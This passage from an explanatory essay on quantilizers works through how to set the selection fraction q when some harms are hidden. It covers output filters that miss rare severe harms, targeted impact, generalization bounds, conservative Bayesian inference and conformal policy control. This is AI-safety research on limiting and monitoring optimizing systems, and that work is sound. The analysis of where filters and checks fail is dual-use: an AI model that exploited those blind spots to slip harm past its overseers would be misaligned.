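so q can shrink about 95-fold for the same budget. An operator who could justify q = 0.01 without the filter can now justify about 0.0001.

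Harms that the filter misses become about 1.05 times as likely (1/0.95), because the remaining probabilities have to add up to 1. This increase is small, and the danger comes from the smaller q. Suppose the harms that the filter detects have a rate of one per million, the harms it misses have a rate of one per 100 million, and the budget is one per ten thousand.

| | No filter, q = 0.01 | Filter, q ≈ 0.0001 |
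|---|---|---|
| Bound on visible harms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bound on invisible harms | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The bound on invisible harms has risen a hundredfold, and the total is now twice the budget. If the operator included invisible harms in the calculation, q would have to be at least 0.00021, which is still about 48 times smaller than before. But the operator would need a rate for these harms to include them, and nobody can see them.

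The 95-fold figure depends on the filter catching 99% of harms by *cost*, not just by number. Suppose 99% of harms have a cost of 10 units and 1% have a cost of 10,000. If the filter catches all the minor harms and misses all the severe ones, it removes 99% of harms but lowers the base cost by only about 4%. Testers are likely to miss this, because they have many examples of common harms and few of severe ones. Even for a single kind of harm, showing with 95% confidence that the filter catches at least 99% requires testing it on 299 known examples and having it catch every one.

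The operators also need a separate way to check the outputs that pass the filter. If they use the same classifier to filter the outputs and to count the harms among the rest, the count will be zero whatever the true rate is.

### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper suggests "targeted-impact" quantilization as a possible way to gain more from optimization without a proportional rise in harm. As MIRI describes it, the designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall. For example, they might let a drug-designing system change the treatment of a disease as much as it can, but require its effects on everything else to stay close to those of human researchers. The bound on the base distribution's harm then needs to cover only harms in the protected domain, which may be easier to measure.

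Jermyn doubts that this improves on the ordinary bound. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, he writes that the proposal seems to produce the same algorithm as an ordinary quantilizer, because Taylor's argument ends with exactly the condition for one. He adds that he is probably missing something and asks for an explanation.

The arithmetic partly supports his doubt. The 1/q theorem applies to any quantity that is never negative, so it limits the benefits of selection as well as the harms. Suppose one drug design in 100 is worth 100 units and the rest are worth nothing, while the average design does 0.5 units of harm in the protected domain. With q = 0.01, the average benefit rises from 1 to 100, and the limit on harm rises from 0.5 to 50. The guaranteed ratio of benefit to harm stays at two to one.

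To do better, the designers have to assume that harm in the protected domain is largely unrelated to success on the task. Selection then raises the benefit a hundredfold and leaves the harm near 0.5. This assumption may be fair for the chemical waste from making a drug, but it is a bad one for a plan that lowers the cancer rate by raising the rate of another fatal illness, since that plan works by causing the harm. On this reading, targeted impact is the ordinary quantilizer plus an assumption about the task. It also adds a risk, because harm outside the protected domain no longer counts towards the base cost.

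### Other assumptions about the proxy

Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher who used to work at MIRI, rejects the rule based on a cost budget. In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), he objects that designers don't know the cost function or how much cost is too much. He would derive q from evidence about how well the system has learned what people want.

In his proposal the system has a probability distribution over possible utility functions, which it might learn from labelled examples of people doing tasks. The designers also have a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on the average error of what the system has learned, for new cases from the same source as the training data. The method then works as follows:

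1. Take every utility function that is consistent with the bound. On average over ordinary behaviour, such a function must agree reasonably well with what the system has learned.
2. For each way of choosing actions, find the utility function in this set that makes its results look worst.
3. Use the way of choosing whose worst case is best.

If the bound limits the average distance between proxy and true utility under the base distribution, the resulting policy is always a quantilizer, as Taylor had already shown. Gillen's bound accounts for the system's uncertainty about each action. The resulting policy is then often a quantilizer, but sometimes it also excludes the top-ranked actions, where the utility estimates are too noisy to trust. In his toy examples, q ranged from 0.63 to 0.02, and better information allowed a smaller q.

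Under Taylor's assumption, excluding the highest-scoring actions has no guaranteed benefit, even if they seem the most suspicious. The designers know only that the base cost is at most B, and the hidden cost could fall on any action. A system that samples between the 90th and 99th percentiles makes every action in that band 1/0.09 ≈ 11.1 times as likely as under the base distribution, compared with ten times for an ordinary quantilizer with q = 0.1. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, leaving out the top 1% lowers the average score from 0.95 to 0.945 and raises the limit on hidden cost from 10B to 11.1B. By the optimality theorem, no other trimming can beat a quantilizer. Always taking the action at the 99th percentile is worse still, because a single fixed action can have a very large density ratio.

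Designers who know where the scores go wrong can beat the quantilizer. In the earlier example, one action in 1,000 scored 100 points too high and true quality was normally distributed. Designers who knew this could discard the top 0.1% and sample from the next 0.1%, where average quality is about 3.4 standard deviations above the base average. But the share of mis-scored actions is hard to measure, and if it is actually two in 1,000, everything they select is mis-scored and average quality is no better than imitation.

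The same difficulty affects Gillen's bound. A test on new data is simple to run, but like any sample of ordinary behaviour it will usually miss tail harms. Theoretical bounds don't need test data but can be very loose. Gillen cites one that puts a handwritten-digit classifier's error at no more than about 16%, when its estimated error was 1.8%. For his own toy examples, he made up a bound more than ten times the actual loss.

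Gillen acknowledges other limits. The training data can include only outcomes that people can evaluate, and the bound provides little assurance in situations with no counterpart in that data. Strong optimization would require very high certainty about what people value, so the method would hold a system back, and its operators would be tempted to bypass the restriction. Gillen has also noted that most of his writing before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is, although that doesn't affect the mathematics.

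A commenter on the post makes the more basic objection that almost any method of restraining an optimizer, including the KL penalty that developers already use, is the best answer to *some* worst-case problem. A proof that a rule is optimal is therefore weak evidence for using it unless the worst-case problem resembles the real one. When harms are hidden, nobody can check that resemblance by sampling.

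### An explicit allowance for unknown harms

Engineers who assess safety-critical software face a similar problem, since they may have to claim a failure rate too low to confirm by testing. One of their methods, *conservative Bayesian inference*, does not require the complete prior that an ordinary Bayesian analysis needs. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 99% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, and then uses the prior that gives the worst result after updating on the test data, out of all those that fit this belief.

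Suppose the test is n harm-free draws and the assessor's doubt is x, here 1%. The worst prior puts the doubtful 1% at a harm rate of about 1/n. A much higher rate would probably have shown up in the sample, and a much lower one would do little harm. When x is small, the doubt adds about

x/(e × n) ≈ 0.37x/n

to the expected harm rate. For 3 million draws and x = 1%, that is 1.2 per billion, so the total is about 2.2 per billion. With a budget of one catastrophe per ten thousand tasks, q can be as small as 0.000022, while the rule of three alone would require 0.01. Nearly all of the difference comes from the assessor's prior confidence. At 50% confidence, q would have to be about 0.0009.

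This works only for harms that the sample could have revealed. For harms that no check can recognise, the doubt stays as large as it was, but the operators can still add an allowance u to the base-cost bound:

q ≥ (B + u)/C.

The 1/q guarantee holds for every possible hidden cost, so it also holds on average over the operators' beliefs about which hidden costs are real. Suppose they think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the base distribution causes an unrecognised kind of catastrophe, at a rate of up to 1 per 10,000 tasks. Then u is 1 in 10 million.

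| Harm-free draws | Bound from sampling (3/n) | Smallest q without allowance | Smallest q with allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1 per million | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| 30 million | 1 per 10 million | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 300 million | 1 per 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| 3 billion | 1 per billion | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |

At 3 million draws, the allowance hardly matters. At 300 million, it makes up ten-elevenths of q, and further sampling cannot bring q below 0.001.

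From that point on, q is the operators' judgement of the unmeasured harm rate divided by their harm budget. If they think the chance of an unrecognised catastrophe is one in 100 and its rate could be one in 1,000, the allowance alone requires q = 0.1. If they think the chance is one in ten, it requires q = 1. Reasonable people could hold either view. Operators who want a particular q can also work backwards to the allowance that permits it. *Embedded Agency* gives a similar warning about the knob. To constrain their judgement, operators could count how often a profession has discovered serious harm in practices it had considered safe, but the count would miss harms that remain undiscovered.

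An allowance also needs a severity cap, because if the unrecognised harm could be of any size, so could u. Leaving the allowance out amounts to setting it to zero. The method's main advantage is that it puts the guess into the calculation, where other people can dispute it.

### Calibrating on a safe policy's record

The rule q ≥ B/C assumes the worst about where harms rank. Operators with records of harm could instead check whether the actions that a new policy favours have done harm in the past. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this idea to decide how far an optimized policy may depart from a safe one. Their method uses *conformal* calibration, a family of statistical techniques that give guarantees for finite samples without assuming a particular model of the data:

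1. Collect actions that the safe policy took, and record the loss from each.
2. Build a cautious version of the optimized policy by limiting each action's probability to β times its probability under the safe policy, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. Estimate this version's average loss by weighting each recorded loss by the density ratio.
4. Add one imaginary draw that has the worst possible loss and the largest weight any action could have.
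5. If the weighted average is within the budget, raise β and try again. Deploy the last version before the first failure, or the safe policy if none passes.

Step 4 is an allowance for a harm that the record happens to miss. A quantilizer shows how much it matters. If n recorded draws contain no harm and the severity cap is S, the test in steps 3 and 4 reduces to

S/(nq + 1) ≤ C, or q ≥ (S/C − 1)/n.

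With 3 million draws, S = 1 catastrophe and the usual budget of one in ten thousand, the smallest q is 0.0033, a third of what the rule of three requires. The method allows a smaller q because its guarantee is weaker. It controls the average loss over many repetitions of the calibration, not the loss with 95% confidence in each one.

The gain is larger when the record contains harms that score low on the proxy utility. Suppose 30 of the 3 million draws are catastrophes, all in the lower half of the ranking. The worst-case rule allows for all of them to rank first, so the 95% upper limit on the base rate would require q ≥ 0.14. The weighted average gives them zero weight once q is below one half. The calibration in effect measures the share of harm in the top fraction, which the 1/q bound leaves unspecified. Like any direct test of the quantilizer, the result applies only to the proxy utility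 tested.

In this method, β limits the density ratio before the probabilities are rescaled, so the final amplification factor can be larger than β. Suppose the optimized policy takes an action with probability 0.9 that the safe policy takes with probability 0.01, and divides the remaining 0.1 among the safe policy's other actions. A limit of β = 10 cuts the first action's probability to 0.1, but rescaling raises it to 0.5, which is 50 times its probability under the safe policy. The calibration uses the rescaled probabilities, so the method's own guarantee still holds, but an operator who also wants a quantilizer's 1/q guarantee must limit the ratio after rescaling.

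The theorem also requires probabilities to change smoothly as β changes. Limiting the density ratio ensures this, but searching over q does not, because an action's probability drops abruptly to zero when the cutoff passes it. Operators would need to fix q in advance or use a smoother rule.

The guarantee also depends on how stable the chosen β is. The average loss can exceed the budget by up to max(C, S − C) × ε, where ε measures the relative change in β when one draw replaces another. For S = 1 and C = 0.0001, an ε of 0.0001 is enough to double the permitted loss. A single catastrophe among the draws could change β by far more than that.

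Prinster and colleagues tested policy control at much higher levels of risk. In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 tokens for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules, and a sequence counted as harmful if it broke the problem's rules. Without control, over 80% of proposals soon did. The method kept the rate near the chosen level, and moderate limits, above 60%, slightly improved the best results because the model wasted fewer attempts. Another experiment, on choosing training data, used a limit of 20%. These experiments show that the method can control common, easily recognised failures, but a budget of one in ten thousand is thousands of times stricter than the limits tested.

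Tail harms also call the method's assumptions into question. The method requires a policy whose average loss is already within the budget, a limit on the worst loss, and situations that occur as often as they did in the record. A harm that nobody recognises is recorded as a loss of zero. Prinster and colleagues say that any policy whose risk the operators accept can serve as the safe one, but that the strength of the guarantee depends on how much the operators know about what is safe.

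The imaginary draw gives some protection against harms that people recognise but have never seen. For the earlier tail harm, with a severity cap of a billion units and a budget of 100 units, the imaginary draw alone adds about 333 units to the average over 3 million draws, so even q = 1 fails the test. The method then returns the safe policy. This is cautious, but it does not prove that the safe policy is within budget.

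### Falling back on imitation

If the operators can't defend any of these assumptions, they can set q = 1 and imitate the base distribution. The expected hidden cost then equals the base cost, even for harms that nobody has measured or recognised. That is enough if the system only has to do no more hidden harm per task than the people it replaces. It doesn't show that the harm is within an absolute budget. If people's own behaviour is too dangerous for the task, the remaining option is not to deploy the system.

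Operators can also justify some selection without bounding the base distribution's harm, by limiting harm relative to its present level. If they would accept twice the present hidden harm, whatever it is, they can set q = 0.5. For normally distributed scores, this raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 for q = 0.01. However, it is difficult to agree to double a harm of unknown size, particularly on behalf of the people who would bear it.

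At q = 1 the proxy utility has no effect on what the system does, so the system finds a new cancer treatment no more often than the researchers it imitates would in the same number of attempts. Its only possible advantage is doing the same work faster, more cheaply and in greater volume. But an imitator that does 100 times as many tasks can cause 100 times as much hidden harm, even if the harm rate per task is unchanged. The imitation also has to be accurate, because setting q = 1 does not correct a learned model's errors.
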